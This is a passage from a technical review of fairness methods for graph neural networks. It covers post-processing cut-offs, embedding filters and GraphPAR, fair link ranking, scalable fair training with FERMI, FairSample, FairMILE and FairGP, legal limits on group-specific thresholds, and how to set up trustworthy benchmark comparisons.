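They warn against using PostProcess on Penn94 and large Pokec-z, where random selection didn't make the predictions fairer. The gaps there were already small, with a GCN on Pokec-z having a ΔSP of only 0.5 points. If half of the protected group had negative predictions, γ = 0.1 would raise the group's rate of positive predictions by five points and open a gap about nine times the original size.

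When scores are available, lowering the cut-off is usually better than choosing people at random. Suppose that 20 per cent of the 700 rejected clients would repay, but 45 per cent of the 100 with the highest scores would. Approving 100 at random adds about 20 good loans and 80 bad ones, while approving the top 100 adds 45 good and 55 bad. ΔSP is zero either way, but accuracy over all 2,000 clients falls by three percentage points with random selection and by half a percentage point with the lower cut-off.

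### Why the edges hardly affect the cost

Once the GNN has produced its scores, none of these rules uses the graph. They use each person's score and group, and sometimes a label. At 4 bytes per entry, this data takes up about 13 MB for all of Wikidata. Sorting the scores takes time roughly proportional to the number of people, regardless of the number of edges. Merchant and Castillo found that PostProcess added negligible running time.

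The bank still has to train the GNN and run it on the graph, and both steps depend on the edges. When clients join or form new ties, the bank must run the model again before applying the cut-offs.

### Could cut-offs replace the other methods?

Cruz and Hardt argue that many complex fairness methods do no better than well-chosen cut-offs. They trained about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. Some were ordinary models, such as gradient boosting, and others used pre-processing or in-processing methods. On each dataset, they took the most accurate model and set cut-offs for each group at every level of tolerance for unfairness. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

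Cruz and Hardt's comparison depends on a step they call unprocessing. A fairness method can look better than cut-offs only because it used a better underlying model or allowed a larger gap. To remove that advantage, they chose the cut-offs that made each trained model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the underlying scores were, and they could then adjust the best scores to any desired gap.

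The theory behind the result comes from Hardt and colleagues. The ideal score is a person's true probability of a positive label, given the features and the group. If a bank had that score, no other method could beat well-chosen cut-offs, with random ones where necessary, under any fairness rule that depends only on decisions, labels and groups. That includes ΔSP and ΔEO. With an imperfect score, they prove for equalized odds and equal opportunity that

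expected loss ≤ best possible loss + 2√2 × d

The best possible loss is the lowest that any predictor can reach under the same fairness rule. The value d is the largest difference, across all combinations of group and label, between how often the actual scores and the ideal scores exceed a given cut-off. If d is 0.05, the error rate could be up to 14 percentage points above the best possible, so even a fairly good score doesn't give a strong guarantee.

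For graphs, the main doubt is whether a GNN's scores are good enough. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting probably comes close to the ideal on their tabular data. GNNs often train on far fewer labels, and some appear to fall well short. FairGB raised GraphSAGE's accuracy on Recidivism by four points, so the untreated model can't have been close to the best possible. In the toy bank, averaging over neighbours removed information that no cut-off could restore.

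Cut-offs can still be useful on graphs, but the bank should apply them to the most accurate GNN it can train, which may well be one trained with a fairness method. On three of the five census datasets in Cruz and Hardt's main experiments, the best starting point was such a model.

The experiments also measured equalized odds instead of ΔSP or ΔEO, and used samples large enough to estimate each group's error rates accurately. On a graph, people who share neighbours tend to have similar scores and labels, so 100 connected people may provide less information about the right cut-off than 100 unrelated ones. A direct test would be to train GNNs with and without fairness methods, unprocess them all, then give the best one suitable cut-offs and compare it with the rest.

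### Legal limits and unequal treatment

All the rules above use the applicant's group to make the decision, which the law sometimes forbids.

In the United States, Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 to address this practice in hiring. Section 703(l) makes it unlawful for employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or to adjust scores on those grounds, for example by adding points to one group's results.

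The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the same grounds, and on marital status and age, with some exceptions. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A method that uses group membership only in training avoids separate cut-offs, but that doesn't by itself make the method lawful.

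With γ at 14 per cent, PostProcess randomly approves one in seven rejected clients in the protected group, so someone who narrowly missed the cut-off has no better chance than someone with the lowest score. The bank would also find it hard to explain to two identical applicants why only one got a loan. If it made a new draw for each application, a client who applied five times would have a 54 per cent chance of at least one approval. The bank could prevent this by making one draw per person and storing the result.

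Changing the decisions also leaves the model's internal representations unchanged. If the bank reuses those representations to detect fraud or set credit limits, any gap between groups can reappear, and each new use needs its own cut-offs.

### Filters on finished embeddings

Chen and colleagues list several methods that try to remove group information from the representations, or embeddings, themselves. Bose and Hamilton's 2019 method creates a filter for each sensitive attribute, and users can choose whether to apply it after training. FairGO passes embeddings through a combination of filters trained against an adversary.

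For example, a simple filter finds the direction that joins the two groups' average embeddings and removes the component along it from everyone's embedding. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the filter deletes the first number and keeps the second. The bank needs to know some people's groups to find the direction, but it can then filter a new applicant's embedding without knowing their group. But deleting the first number may also remove information that helped predict who would repay.

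Filtering needs more access than changing a cut-off, because the bank must have the embeddings. It usually also has to train a new classifier, since the old one was trained on unfiltered data. The computing requirements are still modest. At a width of 128, the embeddings take 35 MB for large Pokec-z and 0.57 GB for Wikidata, and a program can process them in batches without loading any edges.

A filter counts as post-processing only if the GNN stays fixed while the filter learns. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) describes Bose and Hamilton's constraints as terms in the loss that trains the embeddings, with a predictor and an adversary, so the method as described there is in-processing.

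### GraphPAR: an adapter with a guarantee

GraphPAR keeps the GNN fixed but trains new parts on top of it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed it for GNNs already trained without labels, which several teams may want to use for different tasks (*Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness*, 2024).

The method subtracts one group's average embedding from the other's. The result, α, represents the direction of the sensitive attribute. For each person with embedding h, it then creates variants

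h + tα, with t between −ε and ε

A small network called an adapter transforms these embeddings, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. In the RandAT version, the adapter and classifier train on randomly chosen variants, which all keep the person's original label. The MinMax version instead penalises the largest distance between the adapter's output for the original embedding and its output for any sampled variant.

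GraphPAR therefore counts as post-processing for the GNN, but the classifier is trained in the usual way. The method needs labels and the group membership of some people, so it can't correct a vendor's finished decisions. It doesn't need to know which group a new applicant belongs to. The table shows results with DGI, one of three pre-trained models tested. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔSP in percentage points.

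| Graph | DGI without an adapter | RandAT | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 75.7 / 7.9 | 76.9 / 5.9 | 74.4 / 3.8 |
| Large Pokec-z | 67.9 / 4.7 | 67.1 / 1.9 | 68.3 / 1.6 |
| Large Pokec-n | 68.6 / 3.6 | 68.9 / 1.2 | 68.4 / 1.7 |

Both versions narrowed the gap on all three graphs with little loss of accuracy. On Credit, however, approving everyone would still be more accurate.

The guarantee covers individual people. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the inputs of the adapter and the classifier and combine the results, which makes the output change more smoothly. They can then calculate a limit on how far the adapter's output moves as t varies, and a distance it can move without changing the classifier's answer. If the limit is smaller than that distance, the prediction is the same for every t in the range, with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee held for 78 to 96 per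 cent of people with MinMax, depending on the graph and the pre-trained model, but for at most 28 per cent without an adapter.

This doesn't guarantee a small ΔSP. Two groups can differ in ways that α doesn't capture, and the bank could then approve them at very different rates even though no individual's prediction changes with t. Moving someone by the full difference between the group averages takes t = 1 or t = −1, but with ε = 0.5, the value that worked best for DGI with MinMax on Pokec-z, the guarantee would cover only half that distance. It also applies only to the smoothed model, so the bank would have to use that model for its decisions.

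### Post-processing designed for graphs in 2025 and 2026

Few recent post-processing methods are designed for graphs, and the clearest examples adjust predicted links or rankings rather than decisions about individual nodes. In *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) propose MORAL, which reorders a list of recommended links. When the sensitive attribute is gender, it trains separate models for links between two men, between two women, and between a man and a woman. It then fills the list from the top, each time adding the best remaining link from whichever type brings the mix of types so far closest to a target.

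If the target is 50 per cent links between men, 30 per cent between women and 20 per cent mixed, the first three places in the list go to one link of each type, and the first ten contain five, three and two respectively. The reordering is post-processing, but training the separate models is not. The number of models grows quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups would need 55.

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the MORAL experiments and found that the published code calculated the target from node labels instead of link types. After correcting this and other errors, they confirmed that MORAL kept the mix of link types close to the target on all six graphs. Reordering alone reduced the paper's main measure of deviation by 67 per cent compared with the separate models' raw output.

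MORAL's advantage over DetConstSort, an older reordering method, was much smaller in corrected tests than in the original results. Mattos and colleagues had reported that at most 55 per cent of DetConstSort's top 1,000 links were correct on any graph, and almost none on several. In the corrected tests, DetConstSort's share of correct links matched MORAL's to two decimal places on every graph, and its deviation from the target was only slightly larger. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that the target is the mix of links in the original graph. MORAL can therefore keep a model from making existing segregation worse, but it isn't designed to reduce it.

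*k-hop Fairness* includes a post-processing method for link prediction that considers how far apart two people are in the graph. It achieved better trade-offs than existing fair link predictors on the paper's own measure. But calculating that measure takes time proportional to n², where n is the number of nodes, so this kind of post-processing is slow on a large graph.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies two existing methods to rankings of people. FA\*IR, which requires a minimum share of people from the protected group near the top, reduced both the difference in exposure between groups and the ranking error. It also worked with rankings from a GNN, although with one sampling method the ranking remained less accurate for one group than for the other. EPIRA, which makes as few swaps as possible, equalised exposure but did not reduce the error.

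*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), the work closest to node classification, predicts a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The method limits how much that probability differs between groups, and its theory doesn't require people to be independent of each other, so it can apply to graphs. Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal approval, because a bank could reach 90 per cent in both regions while predicting only "may or may not repay" for most clients in one of them.

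## Training fairly on graphs too large to process at once

A bank that only adjusts cut-offs must still train a GNN first. On a graph with hundreds of millions of people, full-batch training is impossible even without a fairness method. The usual solution is mini-batch training, but on a graph each batch requires data about far more people than it contains, and it gives a poor estimate of the gap between groups.

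### Why a small batch can need most of the graph

A GNN with k rounds of message passing needs data about everyone up to k steps away to make one prediction (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). If each person has d neighbours on average, that is about d^k people (Cong, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *FairSample*).

Users in the large Pokec-z graph have about 26 neighbours each, so one prediction draws on about 676 people with two layers and 17,576 with three. With two layers, a batch of 512 users draws on 346,000 neighbours, counting repeats, which is five times the number of users in the graph. The program can process each person only once, but the batch may still need most of the graph.

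### Four ways to reduce the work

Neighbour sampling limits how many of each person's neighbours the program uses in a step. If it draws 20 at random, two layers need 400 people instead of 676, a modest reduction. In a LinkedIn network that Cong and colleagues used, people have about 300 contacts each, so drawing six per person reduces the number from 90,000 to 36.

Uniform sampling leaves the average mix of groups unchanged, but the network averages over fewer neighbours for each person. Drawing five neighbours instead of 26 lowers r²k, the measure from the first section, from about 21 to 4 for Pokec-z, so group membership stands out less during training. It stands out again if the bank uses all neighbours for prediction. Sampling also weakens methods that depend on neighbours from the other group. When 5 per cent of edges cross between groups, a sample of five contains no neighbour from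 the other group 77 per cent of the time. FairDrop is easy to combine with sampling, because the program can apply FairDrop's unequal probabilities as it draws neighbours.

Partitioning splits the graph into parts with few edges between them, and each training step uses one part. Cluster-GCN, the best-known example, splits the graph with a program called METIS. In the eight-client bank, the split that cuts the fewest edges separates the two rings. Homophily rises from 0.89 to 1, and neither part contains both regions, so a fairness penalty can't be used to compare them within a part. Cluster-GCN puts several parts into each batch, which restores some of the missing edges and mixes the groups again.

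Coarsening merges connected people into "supernodes" so that the model can train on a smaller graph. A supernode made from three people in group A and one in group B has no single group, so a fairness penalty has to use each group's share of the supernode and count it as four people. Merging only people from the same group avoids mixed supernodes but leaves the smaller graph as segregated as the original.

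The fourth approach spreads the features along the edges once, before training, and stores the result. A simple network then learns from each person's row without looking up neighbours. For Wikidata, the original features and the results of two rounds of spreading take up about 5.5 GB of main memory. Fairness penalties and adversaries work as they would on an ordinary table, and batches of tens of thousands of people are feasible.

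Masking a feature column before linear spreading gives the same result as masking it afterward, so FairVGNN's masks would need no new pass over the graph. NIFTY would need a second stored copy of the spread features, with the sensitive attribute flipped. A method that changes edges during training would have to repeat the spreading after every change, which removes the advantage of doing it only once, before training.

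The simpler model can be less accurate. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *LPS-GNN* that methods of this kind rely heavily on homophily. On a graph with 20 billion edges, one such method reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.833 for a GCN in their partition-based system.

### How much of a batch's gap is noise

Suppose a model is perfectly fair and gives 30 per cent of each group a positive prediction. A batch of 512 people with a 10 per cent minority contains about 51 members of the minority and 461 others. The difference between the two rates in the batch has a standard deviation of

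√( 0.3 × 0.7 × (1/51.2 + 1/460.8) ) = 0.068

The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 5.4 percentage points, so the fair model appears to have a gap of about five points. ΔEO is even noisier because it covers fewer people.

| Estimate for a perfectly fair model | Average apparent gap |
|---|---|
| ΔSP, ordinary batch of 512 | 5.4 points |
| ΔEO, same batch, 30% positive labels and a true positive rate of 70% | 9.8 points |
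| ΔSP, 256 people from each group | 3.2 points |
| ΔSP, ordinary batch of 8,192 | 1.3 points |
| ΔSP, running average with 90% weight on the past | 1.2 points |

A penalty uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, and probabilities usually vary less. If their standard deviation is 0.2 within each group, the apparent gap in a batch of 512 is 2.4 points.

Besides slowing training, the noise can make the penalty push the model the wrong way. If the true gap is five points, the wrong group appears to be ahead in about 23 per cent of batches like the first one in the table. The model can also reduce the noise, and with it the average penalty, by giving everyone more similar scores. A noisy penalty therefore encourages the collapse to one prediction described earlier, even when no gap remains.

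Drawing equal numbers from each group reduces the noise and ensures that every batch includes the minority. The bank then has to reweight the prediction loss. If a 10 per cent minority makes up half of each batch, it will otherwise count five times as much as it should, so the weights are 0.2 for the minority and 1.8 for everyone else.

A running average combines the group means from many batches using almost no extra memory. But the older means come from earlier versions of the model, so the average lags behind the current model when the weights change quickly.

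The bank can also use a larger sample for the penalty than for the rest of the loss. The gradient of the absolute gap is the sign of the gap multiplied by the difference between the groups' average gradients. The bank can therefore find the sign with a forward pass over many people, without storing activations, then add up the gradients in small batches before updating the weights. This takes extra time but little extra memory.

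### What the theory of stochastic fairness guarantees

Mini-batch training normally converges because a batch's gradient is right on average. Calculating a fairness penalty separately in each batch biases the gradient. According to *Dr. FERMI* (2023), training this way fails to converge and may even produce unfair models.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, solve the problem with a method called FERMI. Its penalty measures how strongly predictions depend on group membership. With two groups and two classes, it equals

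π(1 − π) × gap² / ( p(1 − p) )

where π is the minority's share and p is the overall rate of positive predictions. Squaring a noisy gap makes it too large on average. In the batch of 512, the squared gap of the fair model averages 0.0046, as if the true gap were 6.8 points.

A simplified version of FERMI's solution uses the identity

g² = max over w of ( 2wg − w² )

which holds because the expression is largest at w = g. For a fixed w, the expression contains g but not g², so a batch estimate of g gives the right answer on average. Training adjusts the model to lower the expression and w to raise it. Each update moves w towards the latest estimate of the gap, so w behaves much like the running average in the table. FERMI uses a small matrix instead of a single w, with one entry for each combination of group and class. It also calculates the groups' shares once from the whole dataset, because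 shares that changed from batch to batch would bring the bias back.

Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges with any batch size, even a batch of one person. The proof requires smooth functions, at least one member in every group and a nonzero probability for every class. It guarantees that training approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be the best or fairest model. The number of gradient calculations grows with 1/ε⁵, where ε is the size of the remaining gradient, so halving ε could take up to 32 times as many calculations.

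In tests on census data with a logistic regression, training on batches of four people gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as training on the full dataset. With batches of one, the competing methods did no better than randomly replacing predictions with the majority class.

The convergence proof does not assume that people are independent, so it can cover a GNN if the program draws people at random and uses their complete neighbourhoods. It does not cover neighbour sampling, because a prediction from a few neighbours generally differs on average from one that uses all of them. Partitioning cuts the edges between parts, so even if the parts have equal size and the program draws them at random, the estimates can be right on average only for the graph without those edges. A second theorem extends the guarantee to new people, but it assumes that people are independent,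 which connected people in a graph are not.

*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) corrects the bias by varying the batch size at random. This biases the prediction loss, which then needs its own correction. *f-FERM* (2023) applies the min-max idea to a wider family of dependence measures, again with a convergence proof.

These methods penalise the gap but don't guarantee that it stays below a chosen limit. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that impose such a limit directly and found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the general case, partly because common networks use non-smooth functions. Many GNNs use the same functions, so FERMI's proof does not strictly cover them either.

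### FairSample: choosing neighbours and adding edges

FairSample changes which neighbours each person learns from. It first adds up to 20 edges per person between people who belong to different groups, have the same label and are at most two steps apart. Since few labels are known, an ordinary GCN predicts more, and the method keeps those with a confidence above 0.8. (On graphs where most edges already cross between groups, Cong and colleagues suggest adding edges within groups instead.)

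A sampler then draws neighbours for each training step. It gives a higher probability to neighbours whose features are similar to the person's and to those from the group that is rarer among the person's neighbours. Drawing a neighbour has no useful gradient, so the sampler is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to a lower loss. The loss includes a parity penalty like the one described earlier.

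The sampler balances the groups less than its formula suggests. If a person has 19 neighbours from their own group and one from the other, the balancing rule alone gives that one neighbour half of the total probability. But the program draws with replacement and discards duplicates, so 20 draws yield that neighbour once and about eight of the other 19. The other group's share of the sample therefore rises only from 5 to 11 per cent. Added edges can raise it further.

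The table gives accuracy, then ΔSP, on the large Pokec graphs. The label is whether a user is a student.

| Graph and sensitive attribute | GraphSAGE with penalty | FairGNN with GCN | FairSample | FairSample without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n, region | 67.7 / 1.1 | 66.2 / 2.5 | 67.4 / 0.9 | 68.0 / 1.0 |
| Pokec-z, region | 68.0 / 2.1 | 66.3 / 2.7 | 67.7 / 1.1 | 68.1 / 5.5 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 67.0 / 7.5 | 66.6 / 5.3 | 67.2 / 4.7 | 67.5 / 10.0 |
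| Pokec-z, gender | 66.5 / 1.7 | 66.5 / 2.9 | 67.1 / 1.4 | 67.6 / 1.6 |

FairSample had the smallest gap of the three complete methods every time, but much of this was due to the penalty. Without the penalty, the gap more than doubled in one case and grew fivefold in another. Adding edges helped less, and two of the four results were the same without it, probably because tuning had set the number of new edges to zero.

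The sampler helped more on the LinkedIn graph, which has 40,000 people and six million edges. Cong and colleagues report only differences from FairSample's results on this graph. GraphSAGE with a penalty was 7.2 points less accurate than FairSample, and its gap was 4.9 points larger. The choice of contacts matters more when a program keeps only six of about 300 than when it keeps 20 of 26.

FairSample trained on Pokec-z in 32 seconds, compared with 22 for GraphSAGE with a penalty, and both used about 1.4 GB of GPU memory. EDITS ran out of memory on every graph except the smallest. These results show that FairSample saves memory, but they hardly test the noise problem, because on the larger graphs it trained on only 500 labelled people, who would all fit in one batch of 512. A bank that samples the same way when making predictions would also need to know the groups of an applicant's neighbours,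 though not the applicant's own.

### FairMILE: shrink the graph, then expand it again

He, Gurukar and Parthasarathy (2022), in *FairMILE*, apply coarsening to embeddings, which an ordinary classifier can then use.

Each round of coarsening merges connected people in pairs, which can halve the number of nodes. Among the neighbours not yet merged, the program picks the one with the highest score:

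(1 − λ) × edge score + λ × group difference

The edge score is lower for people with many connections. The group difference is 0 for two people with the same sensitive attributes and close to 1 for two people from different groups. The experiments used λ = 0.5.

After several rounds, a standard method such as DeepWalk computes embeddings for the small graph. FairMILE copies each supernode's embedding to its members and adjusts the copies with a small GCN, repeating this until it has an embedding for every person. The GCN is trained to keep the embeddings close to the copies while drawing together those of connected people from different groups. The GCN takes the sensitive attributes as input, so the bank needs to know everyone's group.

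The fairness term can only influence which of the available neighbours a client merges with. In the toy bank, the edge between A4 and B4 would have by far the highest score. But the program starts with the clients who have the fewest neighbours, and one of A4's neighbours in region A merges with A4 before A4's turn. In the second round, all of region A becomes one supernode and all of region B becomes another.

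He and colleagues prove a related limit. When training fully minimises the fairness part of the loss, the two groups' average embeddings are at most 2(1 − β) apart. β is the share of people in a group who have a neighbour in the other group, using the lower of the two groups' shares. On the Credit dataset, β is 0.676, so the limit is 0.65, while the largest possible distance is 2. The guarantee is weaker on strongly segregated networks, where β is lower.

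The table shows results on Credit, with all methods run on CPUs. He et al. report the standard deviation of the group rates, which is half of ΔSP for two groups, so the table shows twice their figures.

| Method | Time in seconds | AUC | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetMF embeddings | 240 | 74.9 | 5.3 |
| FairMILE with NetMF | 90 | 74.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepWalk embeddings | 570 | 75.1 | 5.0 |
| FairMILE with DeepWalk | 112 | 74.6 | 2.7 |
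| FairGNN | 3,202 | 71.1 | 2.8 |
| NIFTY | 7,735 | 72.4 | 11.0 |
| EDITS | 9,078 | 73.2 | 10.7 |

FairMILE was faster than the embedding methods it builds on and narrowed their fairness gaps with almost no loss of AUC. The speed comparison with the GNN methods is less informative, because people normally train those on a GPU.

On the large Pokec-n graph, coarsening four times with FairMILE reduced NetMF's running time from 1,543 to 205 seconds, but AUC fell from 73.1 to 68.9. Fairness improved very little, because the gap for region was only about half a point to begin with. It therefore makes sense to compare FairMILE with the embedding method alone, to check that there is a gap worth closing.

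### FairGP: attention within parts of the graph

A graph transformer lets each person take in information from everyone else, using learned weights called attention. This needs a score for every pair of people, and one set of scores takes 18.4 GB on large Pokec-z. *FairGP* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) splits the graph with METIS and sets all attention between parts to zero. It also adds leading eigenvectors of the graph to the features, so each person keeps some information about their place in the whole network.

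The paper gives the overall cost as O(n²/c²) for n people and c parts, but that is the cost of a single part. Each part has n/c people and needs (n/c)² scores, so all c parts together need

c × (n/c)² = n²/c

Splitting large Pokec-z into 100 parts puts about 680 people and 460,000 scores in each. The whole graph then needs 46 million scores, compared with 4.6 billion without partitioning. The paper's formula is right for memory if the program processes one part at a time, since the scores for one part take only 1.8 MB. Time grows with n²/c. If the bank keeps the parts the same size and adds more as the graph grows, time grows only linearly.

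FairGP completed 100 epochs on Pokec-z in 6.9 seconds, less than half the time of the fastest competing transformer. It reached 68.5 per cent accuracy with a ΔSP of 0.3 points for region, compared with 67.8 per cent and 1.5 points for FairSIN. The largest graph tested, AMiner-L, has 129,726 nodes.

### Does partitioning remove bias or only useful edges?

Luo and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in fairness to partitioning. They argue that attention concentrates on people with many connections, whose mix of groups can differ from the population's, and that partitioning limits these people's influence.

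Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They compare the column of sensitive attributes before and after attention averages it, and treat a small change as a sign of fairness. But the column doesn't change if each node attends only to nodes in its own group. In the toy bank, averaging within each region would keep the regions fully distinct. By the reasoning in the first section, removing information from the other group should make membership easier to guess.

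Their experiments suggest a different explanation. The table gives ΔSP for a graph transformer without partitions and with Louvain, Leiden and random partitions. Louvain and Leiden group nodes into communities, while random partitioning does not use the edges.

| Graph and sensitive attribute | No partitions | Louvain | Leiden | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, age | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
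| Pokec-n, region | 6.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 6.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Pokec-z, region | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Random partitions had the smallest gap in every row. A random part contains roughly the same mix of groups as the whole population, so its members take in similar averages, whereas a community may consist mostly of one group. Random partitions remove the same proportion of attention within groups as between them, so their advantage is hard to explain by the removal of cross-group attention.

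The baseline without partitions also trained on mini-batches, because the full model ran out of memory. The experiment therefore compares ways of dividing people, but doesn't compare partitioning with training on the whole graph. Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy for the three kinds of partition, so some of the gaps may have narrowed because the model learned less.

The results also don't carry over directly to a GCN, which passes messages only along edges. Splitting its graph into 100 random parts would remove about 99 per cent of the edges. A community-based split keeps more edges but may remove a larger share of those between groups than of those within them. Suppose 95 of 100 edges join people of the same group, and the split cuts six of those and four of the other five. Homophily then rises from 95 to 99 per cent. A bank can check for this by measuring homophily before and after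 the split and counting the parts that contain both groups.

### From a million people to hundreds of millions

The largest graph in the benchmarks by Sasaki and by Dong and colleagues is Wikidata, with 1.1 million nodes. Many papers use far smaller graphs. Liu and colleagues describe the Pokec graphs as large-scale and cite FairMIB's results on them as evidence that it scales.

Companies use ordinary GNNs on much larger graphs. Cheng and colleagues built LPS-GNN for Tencent and ran it on a network of game players with 867 million nodes and 114 billion edges, about 780 times as many nodes and 23,500 times as many edges as Wikidata. The players' features alone would take about 650 GB at 4 bytes per entry. Larger fairness tests may exist, particularly inside companies, but success on Pokec or even Wikidata is weak evidence that a method would work at this scale. Bahi also observes that the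 models at the top of public leaderboards are seldom the ones organisations deploy.

LPS-GNN first groups players with a fast method that repeatedly gives each player the most common label among their neighbours, weighted by the strength of their ties. METIS then combines the groups into parts of similar size, and the model trains on one part at a time on a single 24 GB GPU. Cheng and colleagues report gains in friend recommendation, advertising and cheating detection, but they mainly measure accuracy and speed rather than fairness.

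Several of their design choices could affect fairness. On a graph with 5.9 billion edges, splitting the players into 1,000 parts cut 93 per cent of the edges. If the remaining 7 per cent mostly join people from the same group, the model trains on a far more segregated network than the real one. LPS-GNN also removes the 5 per cent of people with the least influence in each part it trains on. If one group has fewer connections, its members are more likely to be removed.

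Training on fewer parts can improve accuracy. On the graph with 20 billion edges, using 300 of the 6,000 parts (5 per cent) raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.83 and cut training time from 16 hours to three. For a fairness penalty, however, those 300 parts may be a small sample even though they contain about 16 million people. If people within a part are very similar, including more of them adds little information about the rest of the population, and the estimated gap depends mainly on which parts the program drew. Cheng and colleagues leave open the related problem of labels spread unevenly across parts.

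Measuring the finished model's fairness gap would be much easier than training it fairly. A program can compute ΔSP from four running totals, the number of people and the number of positive predictions in each of two groups, which it can add up one part of the graph at a time. The company would still need to know which group each user in a representative sample belongs to.

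## Setting up a comparison that can be trusted

Measuring one model's fairness gap is simple, but comparing two methods requires several choices, and each can change which method looks better. A bank should make these choices before seeing any results, so that it can't pick the ones that suit the method it prefers.

### Fix the measure and the lowest acceptable accuracy

In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a graph of 3,508 athletes from Twitter. The label is whether someone plays basketball or baseball, and the sensitive attribute is race. They compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses the features but not the edges.

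| Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 66.9 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| GCN | 95.2 | 81.1 | 3.5 |

The MLP is fairer by ΔSP, but the GCN is fairer by ΔEO. By the paper's counts, 92 per cent of one racial group and 7 per cent of the other have the positive label, so even perfect predictions would have a ΔSP of more than 85 points. A model can also shrink both gaps by approving more people who won't repay. This would raise the false positive rate, which *FairGSE* (2025) adds to the usual measures.

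The lowest acceptable accuracy affects the comparison just as much. On a modified version of the German dataset, the GCN had an accuracy of 82.1 per cent and a ΔSP of 24.5 points, FairGNN had 77.5 per cent and 18.9 points, and NIFTY had 74.4 per cent and 4.3 points. With a floor of 80 per cent, only the GCN qualifies. With a floor of 76 per cent, FairGNN also qualifies and has a lower ΔSP than the GCN. With a floor of 74 per cent, all three qualify and NIFTY has the lowest ΔSP.

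Without an accuracy floor, a useless model can rank as the fairest. In one of the tests by Qian and colleagues, FairGNN had a ΔSP and ΔEO of exactly zero on the NBA graph, but its F1 score was also zero, which means it found no positive cases. The floor should be higher than the accuracy of predicting the most common label for everyone. On German that accuracy is 70 per cent, so a floor of 68 would accept a model that approves every client. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, avoids this problem because it is 50 per cent for any model that gives everyone the same prediction.

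### Choose graphs on which the edges matter

Qian and colleagues argue that the graphs usually used to test fair GNNs are poorly suited to the task. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP, averaged over five runs.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Recidivism | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
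| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Large Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Large Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

On Recidivism and Credit, the MLP was more accurate than all three graph models and had a smaller ΔSP. The edges in these two graphs and in German join people with similar features, so they mostly duplicate information already in the features. They can also mislead a model, because about a quarter of the edges in German and Credit join two people from the larger group who have different labels.

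The criticism goes too far in places. Qian and colleagues write that the MLP beats the fairness methods on every measure, but on German both FairGNN and NIFTY had a smaller ΔSP. They also conclude that all six graphs lack meaningful edges, yet the GCN was three to five points more accurate than the MLP on Pokec and NBA. On Pokec, the fairness methods lost most or all of that advantage, which is useful for a test to detect. The further objection that merging several occupations into two labels oversimplifies the Pokec data applies regardless of the quality of the edges.

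The seven replacement graphs are two artificial graphs; modified versions of German, Recidivism and Credit; the graph of athletes; and a Twitter graph of 6,951 people in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On all seven, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP but had a larger ΔSP, so fairness methods had an accuracy gain to preserve and a gap to reduce. Their results depended heavily on the graph. FairGNN cut ΔSP from 22.0 to 1.2 points on one artificial graph but only from 25.2 to 22.8 on the Twitter occupation graph. NIFTY increased ΔSP on both artificial graphs.

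The modified graphs are weaker evidence than the Twitter ones. To make the German graph's edges more useful, Qian and colleagues deleted 4,000 edges between people with different labels and added 2,500 between people with the same label. The edges then partly encode the labels, so the GCN's higher accuracy follows from the edits. None of the replacement graphs has more than 30,000 nodes, so they don't test whether a method scales.

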